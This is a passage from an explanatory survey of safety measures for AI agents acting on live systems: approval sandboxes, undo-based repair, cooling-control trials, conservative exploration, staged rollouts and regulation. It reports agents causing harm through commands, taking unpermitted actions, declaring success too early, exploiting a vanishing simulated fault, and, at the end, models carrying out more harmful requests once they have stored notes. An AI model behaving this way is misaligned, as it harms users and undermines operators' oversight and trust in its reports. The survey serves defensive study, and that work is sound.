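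*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that checks what a command did before deciding whether to keep the result. Caper takes a snapshot of the container and runs the command with the network switched off. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A separate language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. This helps with commands whose effects depend on other files. The same command to clean and rebuild a project might delete only old build files in one folder but all the source code in another.

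The researchers compared Caper with other systems on 682 programming tasks where an obvious approach causes harm, and on 102 tasks where the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run:

| System | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |
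| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The last row gives the fairest comparison with auto mode and YoloFS, because they also ran inside Claude Code. YoloFS did worse than Caper partly because it relies on the agent that made a mistake to undo it, and partly because undoing an action can't take back a password that has already left the machine.

Caper achieved this without blocking much harmless work. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and Caper blocked 1% of the twins. Without the report of effects, the same language model blocked 62% of the twins and still let harm through in 18% of the dangerous tasks. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, in addition to the roughly three seconds the model took to decide. These results are strong, but the researchers built the second set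 of tasks themselves and ran each task only once. Neither set includes an attacker who knows about Caper, and a program may behave differently on the live system than it did in the sandbox.

### Repairs that may not leave things worse

STRATUS applies the same idea to whole repair plans on a cloud service. It measures how bad the situation is with a single number:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

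The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. A repair agent records the starting state and runs a plan of at most 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterward, the changes stay. Otherwise, a second agent undoes them in reverse order. Only one agent may change the system at a time, and STRATUS rejects any action it can't undo or convert into a reversible one.

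Severity may rise during a plan. To upgrade a service, the agent might have to stop it first, which raises severity from 15 to 22 before the upgrade lowers it to 11. If the upgrade is faulty, severity might go from 15 to 24 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Customers still notice the outage in the meantime. The rule guarantees that severity between plans never exceeds its starting level, because every plan either ends no worse than it began or is undone.

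Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, while the best of the other agents solved 6. STRATUS solved only 2 when Chen and colleagues limited it to one attempt, and 3 when they let it retry without undoing failed attempts. So most of the benefit came from retrying from a clean state, which suggests that undo can make an agent more capable as well as safer. Retrying with undo took longer, averaging 812 seconds per problem compared with 73 for a single attempt.

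Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the models date from 2024. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second set, ITBench, but in eight problems it exploited a simulated fault that vanished after a restart, whereas a real misconfiguration would persist. More recent work suggests that the difficulty remains. *Incident-Arena* (2026) lists common failures, including repairs that don't last, agents that declare success too early and actions they had no permission to take. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

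The guarantee also covers only what the severity number measures. If the agent deletes an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year, no alert goes off and the change stays. A repair that fails an hour later still passes the check, so the owner should keep snapshots for some time after a transaction succeeds. And the proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues admit is hard when a change involves an application's own data or an outside service.

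### What no snapshot restores

Some effects are beyond any snapshot because they happen outside the system or can't be reversed physically:

| Effect | What helps beforehand | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sent messages | Hold them until the checks are complete | Send a correction |
| Payments | A spending cap and a person's approval | Ask for a refund, perhaps minus a fee |
| Leaked data or passwords | Keep them out of reach and the network closed | Replace the password; leaked data stays leaked |
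| Changes to outside services | Allow only services with a known way to cancel | Cancel the order or shut down the rented machine, and pay for the time used |
| Worn equipment | Limit hours at high speed or temperature | Replace the part |
| Requests that failed during an outage | Test on the copy first | Apologise or compensate |

The most useful precaution for messages and payments is to delay them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The system lets the agent make the bookings immediately, because the system can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole trip is settled. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email. In a test with 1,000 messages, it held back all 500 that should not go out and released all 500 that should. With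 no failures in 500 tries, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. The test also assumed that somebody had correctly marked the messages as irreversible.

Atomix had a smaller lead when the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail at random. It completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly, while a simpler method that returns to a checkpoint and replays the steps completed 16. Most other methods completed at most two.

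Restoring a snapshot can cause new outside effects. If the agent's memory is restored to before it sent a payment, it may send the payment again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists such duplicates among the main failures after a restart, and reports that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any rollback. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same number. The record of past payments and messages should also be kept outside the snapshot.

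A delay can be simple to build. IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes a cleaning company whose agent files job records and might overwrite a correct one, which could affect payouts. The consultant who helped deploy the agent added a temporary store for new records, so an employee gets a notice and can undo a mistake.

### The cost in realism

The main objection to tight limits is that they remove the conditions an agent needs to learn from. If the copy of the server has no visitors, every cache size looks equally good. If every download fails, the agent may learn to avoid tasks that need one. Limits can also block legitimate work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some sandboxes stopped test suites and builds from running, and that repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox led users to switch it off entirely. Even with Caper,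 agents safely completed fewer of the 682 tasks (49%, compared with 57% without any approval) because they more often declined or stopped to ask.

A sandbox can isolate an agent and still be realistic. Huang and colleagues designed DeepSeek's sandboxes to run unmodified software, including browsers and package managers, and the platform handles about three million sandboxes a day on some 160 computers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model training on this platform, with several of the programming tools that developers use, kept improving on a programming benchmark. The paper didn't compare this with training under looser limits, so the result shows only that an agent can learn a lot inside a sandbox. If a task needs an outside service, the owner can supply a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder answer.

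The owner can also widen the limits as the work requires. YoloFS prompts the user when a program first tries to open a protected folder, so the user doesn't have to predict every folder the program will need. The STRATUS results suggest that an agent with a reliable undo can try bolder changes than an agent without one.

A copy of the server doesn't recreate its real visitors. The owner can replay last month's traffic on the copy, but recorded visitors don't leave when a page is slow or come back when it gets faster. A language-model agent that fixes bugs may never need those reactions, but an agent that tunes response times has to learn from them, so it must finish its learning on the live server.

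## Experimenting on live infrastructure

An agent that has to learn from real visitors or real weather will eventually control equipment that is in use. Data-centre cooling has the best public record of such trials. The operator wants to save energy without letting the servers overheat, and usually has an older controller that can take over if the agent does badly.

### Trials on cooling systems

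*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning system that ran the fans and water valves on a large server floor at Google. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes another system that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how that system's method was adapted to a university campus and a mixed-use building, in work with the equipment company Trane. Outside Google, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, using a policy learned from records.

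| Trial | What the system could change | Time on live equipment | Fallback | Gain | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google server floor | Fan speeds and valve openings, within a range based on past operation | 3 hours of random exploration, then about a day of control | None described | Potentially about 9% of the floor's cooling costs | No count given, but conditions were close to target in 86% of the data |
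| Google data centres | Cooling settings, within deliberately narrow limits | Nine months of published results | On-site rules | 12% better efficiency at launch, about 30% after nine months | No figures given |
| Campus and mixed-use building | 12 settings, such as a chiller temperature of 4 to 11 °C | 3 months each, on alternate days | The old rule-based controller | 9% and 13% less energy | About as many as under the old controller |
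| Chinese server rooms | Fan speeds and valve openings on 4 cooling units, then 6, then all 10 or 11 | Over 2,000 hours in total | None described, but the old controllers ran the units outside the trial | 14% to 21% less cooling energy relative to server energy | None |

The first trial had the most random exploration. Every 30 seconds, the system moved each fan and valve by a random amount:

new setting = max(lowest, min(highest, old setting + v))

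Here v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. If a fan may run at 40% to 70% and Δ is 5 points, a fan at 68% goes to 70%, not 72%, when v is +4. Past operation showed which range was safe. Δ limited the size of each change because large, sudden changes can wear out the hardware.

Lazic and colleagues trained one model on the three hours of random trials, another on a week of data from the old controllers, and a third on three hours in which the system always took the action it estimated to be best. Each model then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. Under comparable conditions, cooling with the first model cost 7% less than with the second and 22% less than with the third. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the week of data contained little information about the effects of other settings. A day per model is a short test, though, and cooling with the old controllers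 still cost less when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool.

Luo and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their old controller had repeated many of its settings so consistently that a model trained on its records ignored the agent's actions and predicted energy use only from the weather and the building's load. The model's average error still looked good, so the team tested each new model on several dozen relationships that engineers already understood, such as the waste from running two chillers when one is enough. They also eventually trained only on data from days when the agent was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

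Their agent explored far more selectively than the random walk. Every five minutes, it considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings and used ten neural networks to predict the effects of each. Much as in SafeOpt, it discarded a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation broke a limit. For 95% of its decisions, it then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use after adding the standard deviation, which favours familiar settings. For the other 5%, it subtracted the standard deviation, which made uncertain but promising settings more likely to be chosen. The agent therefore took about 14 exploratory actions on each day it was in control, and all of them had passed the same filter.

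Writing down the limits was a large part of the work. Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, and the managers had never needed to state such rules exactly before. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action, so the old controller took over. It also took over if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, and a person at Trane then had to flip a switch before the agent could resume. The team found other mistakes in the limits by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times the old controller had taken actions that the agent's limits forbade, and the engineers relaxed those limits.

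The agent looked only 15 minutes ahead, so the team kept two slower decisions out of its control. It could not set the order in which the chillers take turns, because that order can change only every few weeks and the agent would have had to predict weeks ahead. A simple hand-written rule decided how many chillers ran, because each one had to stay on or off for at least two hours.

In Google's own data centres, the cloud system checked each action against the operators' list of limits, and the local control system checked it again against its own. Operators could also take over at any time. Gamble and Gao say that the narrow limits gave up some savings for safety, and that Google planned to widen them as the technology matured. Their 30% saving is measured against historical performance, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of it. The test in the two buildings is stronger because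 the controllers alternated days, so both worked in similar weather, and the researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each handover.

The system in Google's data centres may not have been a reinforcement learner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as one without a public primary source, though Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and Trane, say their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one used there. Whether it was a reinforcement learner matters less to an operator than the limits, which would be the same for any system that changes its behaviour as data come in. The survey also describes the work in the two buildings as field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

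### From live exploration to records and simulators

Later projects moved away from exploring on live cooling equipment. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that Meta trained its policy in a simulator because a policy that learns online might breach service requirements or let the equipment overheat.

Zhan and colleagues trained their policy on 15 to 20 months of records from each room, without a simulator or live exploration. An operator can retrain it on newer records every few months. They also smoothed the live policy's commands by averaging its last five outputs. To compare their method with riskier ones, they built a small test room with 22 servers. Two of the competing methods used less energy there but let the air get warmer than a commercial data centre would have tolerated.

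The absence of violations in 2,000 hours is encouraging but still consistent with a true rate of about one a month. In the first room, the cooling units used 4.4% as much electricity as the servers under the old controllers and 3.4% when the policy controlled all of them. That is a 21% cut in the units' share, but the saving equals only about 1% of the servers' electricity use. The main comparison with every unit under the policy's control lasted only 24 hours in one room and 55 in the other.

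Companies reported further deployments in 2026 but gave less evidence for them. FLUIX AI (2026) announced that its software had run the cooling at TenHats, a data centre in Tennessee, for several months within limits set by the operators. It reported no breaches of the service agreement and a 6.6% improvement in the ratio of the site's total energy use to that of its computers. The announced saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day is modelled. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management*, an undated company account, describes an agent that monitors the power use of server racks and adjusts the coolant before the heat arrives. Phaidra compared it with the existing controls on live NVIDIA and CoreWeave clusters.

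These percentages are hard to compare because one refers to a whole site's energy ratio, another to a chiller plant and a third to the fans on a server floor. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such figures may be of little use to operators for estimating their own savings.

### Microsoft's agents on their own servers

Unlike a cloud-based cooling agent, the server agent competes for processor time with the work it is supposed to help. If the server gets busy, the agent may be too slow to correct a mistake. SOL, the Microsoft framework behind the clock-speed agent, addresses this problem. At the time, 77 management agents ran on servers in the Azure cloud, and Wang and colleagues judged that 35% of them could benefit from learning on the server itself.

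SOL splits each agent into two loops. One collects data, updates the model and makes predictions. The other, the actuator, changes the settings. The actuator doesn't wait for the model, so it can return the server to a safe setting while the learning part is stuck. Four checks protect the clock-speed agent:

| Check | When it triggers | Response | Result in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A reading is physically impossible | Discard it | With 5% false readings, performance was unaffected; without the check it fell by 17% |
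| Model | Over the last ten decisions, high speeds have earned too little compared with the normal speed | Use the normal speed, apart from random trials | A broken model raised power use by 18%; without the check, by 268% |
| Delay | No usable prediction for five seconds | Return to the normal speed | A 30-second stall raised power use by 3%; without the check, by 36% |
| Actuator | The processor has done little useful work for 100 seconds | Return to the normal speed and stop acting until work picks up | Less power wasted in long idle periods |

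The last check doesn't depend on the model. It calculates

α = (active cycles − stalled cycles) / all cycles

A cycle is stalled when the processor is waiting, for example for data from memory. If 300 of 1,000 cycles are active but 200 of those are stalled, α is 0.1, and a faster clock would mostly add stalled cycles. The check uses the 90th percentile of α, so a brief pause in the work doesn't trigger it.

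Every SOL agent also needs a clean-up routine. For the clock-speed agent, the routine kills the agent and sets every core to the normal speed. It has to work whether the agent is running, frozen or already stopped, without relying on the agent's internal state, and running it twice must do no harm. An engineer on call can therefore use it without knowing how the agent works.

The server's owner could write a similar routine that stops the agent, sets the medium clock and the default cache, and restarts the scheduled jobs. It should stop the agent first, because an agent that is still running might change the settings back. The owner should also start the routine from a separate account that the agent can't access. But the routine resets only the settings, so it can't bring back a deleted file or undo months of wear.

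The checks reduce harm but don't eliminate it. Another SOL agent moves rarely used data to slower memory while trying to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a workload Wang and colleagues designed to be difficult, it met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with them. A third agent lends idle processor cores to other programs. Its data check cut the slowdown in the customer's slowest requests from as much as 40% to well below 10%.

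All these results come from a single test server, and the researchers injected the faults themselves, so the checks were tested on problems their designers had foreseen. The tests also don't show whether an agent like this would shorten a processor's life, because the highest speed was 2.3 GHz on a processor built for up to 2.6 GHz.

### Paying for trials with past performance

Safeguards like these limit each mistake, but the owner also has to decide how much performance to give up for learning in total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. *Bandit* is the standard name for a learning problem in which each choice earns a reward and has no effect on later choices. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the rule as

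r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) × t × r_b, for every t

The left side is the agent's total reward up to time t, r_b is the old controller's reward per step, and α is the share of the old controller's reward that the owner will give up. With α = 5%, the agent's total must never fall below 95% of what the old controller would have collected by that time.

The server earns 0.90 a minute under the fallback controller, or 54 an hour, so the floor rises by 51.3 an hour. Each normal hour adds 2.7 to the surplus. An hour-long trial that might earn nothing would cost 51.3, so the agent has to save up for 19 hours first. After 20 hours it has then earned 19 × 54 = 1,026 at worst, exactly 95% of 1,080. Trials with a better worst case need less:

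| Least the trial hour can earn, compared with a normal hour | Normal hours needed first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 95% or more | 0 |

Successful trials also allow later ones by adding to the surplus. An hour at the low clock yields 88.8, which adds 37.5 to the surplus, as much as 14 normal hours. Using these gains for more trials is reasonable while every loss is temporary. But a large surplus also allows the agent some very bad hours, so the owner may want to cap it.

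The timing of the check matters. In simulations in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), algorithms that checked the rule at every step never went below the floor. An ordinary learner did, and so did a version that checked only at set times, which fell below it between checks. If the server's owner checks the total only at midnight, the agent could earn nothing for the first 72 minutes of the day and still pass. With a check at every step, it would need almost 23 hours of normal earnings before it could risk that.

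The owner also has to know the old controller's average reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) first assumes that this is known, then covers the case where the algorithm has to estimate it. If the owner puts the reward at 0.86 when it is actually 0.90, a floor set at 95% of the estimate is only about 91% of the true reward.

In reinforcement learning, the loss from a trial is harder to calculate because the trial affects what comes after it. The old controller may not earn its usual reward as soon as it takes over again. Suppose the trial empties the server's cache, and the server earns only half its normal reward for the next 30 minutes while the cache refills. The agent then needs 23.5 hours at the normal reward, instead of 19, to make up for the trial and its aftermath.

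### Damage that no surplus can repay

Under the rule, later reward can make up for any loss, which makes no sense for permanent damage. Suppose the server has run normally for 30 days (720 hours) and then an experiment wipes the disk. The surplus is 720 × 2.7 = 1,944, and each hour without reward reduces it by 51.3, so the total falls below the floor about 38 hours after the wipe. An algorithm that predicts how much reward a trial will lose could reject the experiment in advance, but only if it predicts that the disk will be wiped and counts all the reward lost afterward.

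Smaller permanent losses may never break the rule. An agent that permanently slows the server by 4% stays above a 95% floor. If the owner then measures the old controller again on the slower server and uses the result as the new baseline, another 4% loss becomes acceptable. After twelve such rounds, the server is at 61% of its original performance. The owner should keep the first baseline and correct it only for changes that the agent didn't cause.

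The total also has to measure the right thing. In the *TuxBot* tests, the Linux tuner caused delays but cut throughput by only about 7%, so a floor on total throughput would barely have registered them. With the floor at 95% of normal, each minute like that would have fallen short by 2% of a normal minute's output, which 24 seconds of normal running would make up. A floor on processor statistics might also have missed the slower database responses in the same tests.

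For a power grid, a 95% floor on the energy delivered in a year would permit an 18-day blackout. The operator would need limits on line loads and voltage at every moment, and could use a conservative rule only for the costs of running the grid within those limits. The server's owner can likewise apply the rule to energy use and response times, and keep the separate limits on lost files and wear in force however large the surplus is.

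### A staged rollout

An operator with many similar machines can also limit damage by starting with a few of them. In the trial in China, the data centre first let the researchers control only 4 cooling units in each room, then 6, and finally all of them. Google's first system, in 2016, instead only made recommendations, which people carried out.

Suppose the owner now has 200 servers, each of which normally drops 10 requests a day. A plan might look like this:

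| Stage | Servers | Waiting time | Normal number of failed requests | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 0 | 7 days | Not affected | Any recommendation outside the limits |
| First server | 1 | 7 days | 70 | 87 |
| Small group | 10 | 7 days | 700 | 753 |
| Quarter of the fleet | 50 | 14 days | 7,000 | 7,167 |
| Whole fleet | 200 | No end date | 14,000 a week | 14,237 in a week |

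At every stage, a lost file, an overheated processor or a failure of the fallback controller should also stop the rollout at once. Each stage lasts at least a week so that it includes the weekend and every scheduled backup.

The stopping thresholds are two standard deviations above normal, assuming failures are independent. With one server, the agent has to cause about 24% more failures before the owner can tell the increase from bad luck. With 50 servers over two weeks, a 2.4% increase is enough. Real failures often come in clusters, since one network fault can affect every server at once. The owner should therefore compare the group with servers outside the agent's control during the same days, and allow for more variation than the table does.

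Someone with a single server can start the agent on a few hours or a narrow range of settings instead of a few machines. The agent might run on alternate days, as in the two commercial buildings, and begin within one clock step of the medium setting. Alternating days gives a fair comparison of running costs, but any permanent damage affects the only machine.

Rare disasters can easily go undetected through all the stages. The three trial groups add up to 777 server-days. If the agent permanently ruins an average of one server per 4,000 server-days, there is an 82% chance that it ruins none during the trials. On all 200 servers, the same agent would ruin about 18 in a year.

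The plan can also miss slow damage, which then affects all the servers at about the same time. Suppose the agent's settings wear out a processor in 120 days. The first server starts on day 8 of the plan and fails on day 128. By then the last 150 servers have been under the agent's control for 92 days and have used up 77% of their processors' lives. A longer wait would help only if it lasted for months, so limiting the causes of wear, such as hours at top speed, is more practical than waiting for failures.

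### Legal and official limits

The European Union's AI Act applies its main rules on continued learning and real-world testing to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction mentions systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that only makes one web server more efficient would probably fall outside this category. The classification is less clear for an agent that controls cooling in a large data centre, because the definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property.

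If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs become the input for later decisions. A substantial change to the system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore declare in advance that an agent will adjust its estimates within a fixed range of settings. A new kind of action added later would be harder to cover in such a declaration.

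The Act also has rules for testing these systems under real conditions before release. The provider needs a test plan and the approval of the national market surveillance authority. A test may last up to six months, extendable by another six, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That last condition would be hard to meet for an agent that can delete data or damage equipment.

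Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the category that includes critical infrastructure. Anyone planning a trial should check the dates in the current version of the Act.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is non-binding cyber security guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means computer systems that control physical equipment. The guidance comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. It recommends that owners and operators understand the risks of AI, consider whether they have a good reason to use it, test it continuously, and build in oversight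 and ways to fail safely.

Its examples are more cautious than the cooling trials. For local controllers, they are small models, trained beforehand by engineers, for tasks such as detecting faults or keeping equipment in a known safe state. For supervising a whole site, they include predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators. CISA and its partners also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely without it. An operator who plans to switch the agent off in an emergency therefore needs staff who still practise running the plant by hand.

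## Running for weeks: resets, wear, drift and stopping

Researchers usually train an agent in short attempts. After each one, a program or a person returns the system to its starting state, so the effects of one attempt don't carry over to the next. A live system isn't reset, so for 30 days the server agent starts each minute in whatever state the previous minute left.

A policy can fail simply because it starts from an unfamiliar pose. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a small robot arm and trained it on human demonstrations to put a cube in a tray. The policy succeeded on its first try when run on its own, but failed all five times when the arm had to make one attempt after another. Every demonstration had started from the same pose, while each of these attempts started wherever the last one had ended. The researchers fixed this by returning the arm to the original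 pose between attempts.

### Learning to return

A robot that can't get back to its starting state has to wait for a person, and it learns nothing in the meantime. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, let the agent learn to undo its own work. A forward policy learns the task, and a reset policy earns reward for reaching states like the starting one, such as standing upright. They take turns:

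1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The agent looks up Q(s, a), its estimate of how well the reset policy could still return after that action.
3. If Q(s, a) is above a threshold, Q_min, the agent takes the action and the forward policy continues.
4. Otherwise the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. It also takes over when the forward policy's time is up.
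5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, a person resets the system.

If a successful return is rewarded with 1 and a failed one with 0, Q(s, a) is the chance of returning to the home state after taking action a in state s. Suppose the server agent estimates a 97% chance of returning after it moves the cache to another disk. A Q_min of 0.9 would allow the move, but the owner's specification requires 99.9%, so the reset policy takes over. At first the reset policy can return from only a few states, so it interrupts the agent often. As it improves, the agent can go further from the home state.

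Like SOOPER, the method accounts for uncertainty by comparing the estimates of several networks, normally 20. With a single network, an agent failed to learn to push a puck and still needed many manual resets.

All the experiments were simulated. With the full method, the puck-pushing agent eventually earned as much reward as one that got a manual reset after every attempt, with half as many resets. A robot learning to run along a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck after falling off. In the puck task, allowing four return attempts instead of one cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

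Returning to the start also helped when nothing could go wrong. In a task that involved catching a ball on a string in a cup, an agent without resets learned to keep the ball in the cup, which earned full reward, so it got no more practice at catching it.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent, like one exploring at random, has to encounter a danger, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it. They also count all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

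Confirming that a learned reset works also takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, the server agent would need about 3,000 returns without a failure. At 72 returns a day, that takes about 42 days, which is longer than the whole run. An owner who has a trusted fallback controller would do better to use that as the reset policy and take only the rule for interrupting the agent from the learned-reset method.

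### Practice without a person in the room

Later projects needed much less human involvement. Telrandhe and Sharma describe a 2021 project that trained a robot hand for over 60 hours without human resets, using a set of tasks in which the end of one could serve as the start of another. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists other approaches, including a robotic teacher that resets the scene and supports a humanoid robot as it learns. In the paper's own system, a vision-language model runs the practice loop.

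A low number of manual resets can be misleading, though. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that the robot may still depend on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or corrections from experts. It recommends recording these along with the resets.

Practice also takes time and wears the hardware even when nobody has to step in. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm alternated between putting the cube in the tray and taking it out. Its policies no longer changed, so this tested running without resets, not learning. In a first ten-minute session, 6 of 11 attempts succeeded, and the failures took up 56% of the time spent on attempts. Near the end, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it. Its program had no rule for giving up, so it would have kept trying, with each attempt taking 48 seconds.

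The obvious remedy is to ask for help after two failures in a row. The researchers compared this with the old rule over 51 minutes:

| | Keep trying | Ask after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 | 21 of 32 |
| Attempt time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
| Human help per success | 0.14 times | 0.29 times |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

Most of the extra human time went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule. But the limit didn't save any time, because failures didn't come in streaks. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as for all such attempts. Five sessions are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that a retry limit helps mainly where a failure leaves the system in a worse state or where each retry is itself risky.

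Under the old rule, the arm's joints moved a total of about 7,700 degrees per success. At 1.2 successes a minute, a month of continuous practice would add up to about 1.1 million full turns. Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet checked how well total joint movement predicts wear, but an owner can at least measure it and set a limit, like the server's limit of 40 hours at top speed.

### Limits that go out of date

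Suppose that the server's processor settles at 74 °C at top speed on day 1, and that dust in the fan adds 0.4 degrees a day. On day 29 it settles at 85.2 °C, above the firm limit of 85 °C. A rule that permits top speed is now wrong, but a rule that limits the measured temperature still works. Limits on measurements therefore tend to last longer than limits on settings, but they depend on the sensor. A sensor that reads 2 degrees low would show 83.6 °C on day 30, when the true temperature was 85.6 °C.

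*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested how learning agents cope when the machine changes. The simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and every million steps they lost a leg or got one back. Existing methods generally did not both keep the robots within the limit and preserve skills learned earlier. Penalising changes to the parameters that had mattered most before helped only in part.

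Forgetting matters for the server because earlier conditions can return. Once somebody cleans the fan, an agent that has forgotten how the server behaved in the first week has to explore it again. The test was also easier than real wear in two ways. The agents knew when a change had happened, whereas dust builds up without any signal to the agent. The speed limit also allowed some violations as long as the average was low enough.

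An agent can allow for drift by trusting old measurements less. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) does this by raising the uncertainty of each measurement as it ages. In the earlier SafeOpt example, the cautious estimate for a 5 GB cache was 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. If age raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.16, the estimate falls to 0.48, and the agent has to stop using that setting until it has fresh evidence. This caution made the method learn more slowly in a test with gradual drift. In tests on real hardware with sudden changes, the method found good settings for each new condition without breaking its limits.

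*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) deals with changes that nobody measures. It assumes a minimum time between changes, which suits a drone that picks up a new load better than a fan that clogs a little every day.

### What to recheck, and when to pause

When the agent is updated or the machine changes, the operator has to find out which of the old safety evidence still holds. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the cost estimates, the uncertainty ranges and the routes back against current conditions before exploring further. The safe set may have to shrink, and if no available trial is safe under the updated assumptions, physical exploration has to pause.

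Going back to an earlier policy can't repair a mechanical fault or restore the old friction, and it may make things worse. The server agent learned its day 1 policy with a clean fan, so that policy would use top speed more freely than the current one.

For the server, the checks might look like this:

| What has changed | What may no longer hold | Check before exploring again |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy | The alarms and filter may never have met the states it now reaches | Run the policy, filter, alarms and fallback controller together on a copy |
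| The fan or processor | Temperature predictions, and the safety of the home state itself | Measure the temperature at each clock speed, starting with the lowest |
| The web software | Safe cache sizes | Repeat the cache tests on an updated copy |
| The number of interventions | The agent may be safer, or somebody may have made the alarms less sensitive | Compare the actions the agent proposed with those the server carried out |

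Risk also adds up over successive versions of the agent. The total chance of a violation is at most the sum of the limits for each version, even if the versions affect one another. If the server agent changes its policy daily and each version has up to a 0.1% chance of causing permanent loss, the total over 30 days could reach 3%, three times the owner's 1% limit. Resets and rejected trials add to the total too. With 72 returns a day, each with a one in a million chance of losing a file, the returns add about 0.2% over the 30 days, a fifth of the limit.

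Zhou and colleagues based their advice on studies of separate components and found little evidence on how safety holds up over many rounds of self-improvement. The advice to pause is still sound because pausing only delays learning, and a server, for example, still serves its visitors under its fallback controller.

### What stored experience does to an agent

A language-model agent can drift while its parameters and the machine stay the same, because its notes accumulate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that write a short note after each task and look up the three most relevant notes before a new one. They gave seven models notes from harmless tasks only, such as browsing websites or doing household chores in a simulator. Then they gave each model harmful requests, with and without the notes, and measured how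 many it carried out. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Harmful web tasks, without notes | With notes | Harmful household tasks, without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 25.3% | 28.6% |

The rate rose for all seven models on these two tests and on a third. Claude's increase on the web test was only six tasks out of 100, but all 21 results are unlikely to have increased by chance.

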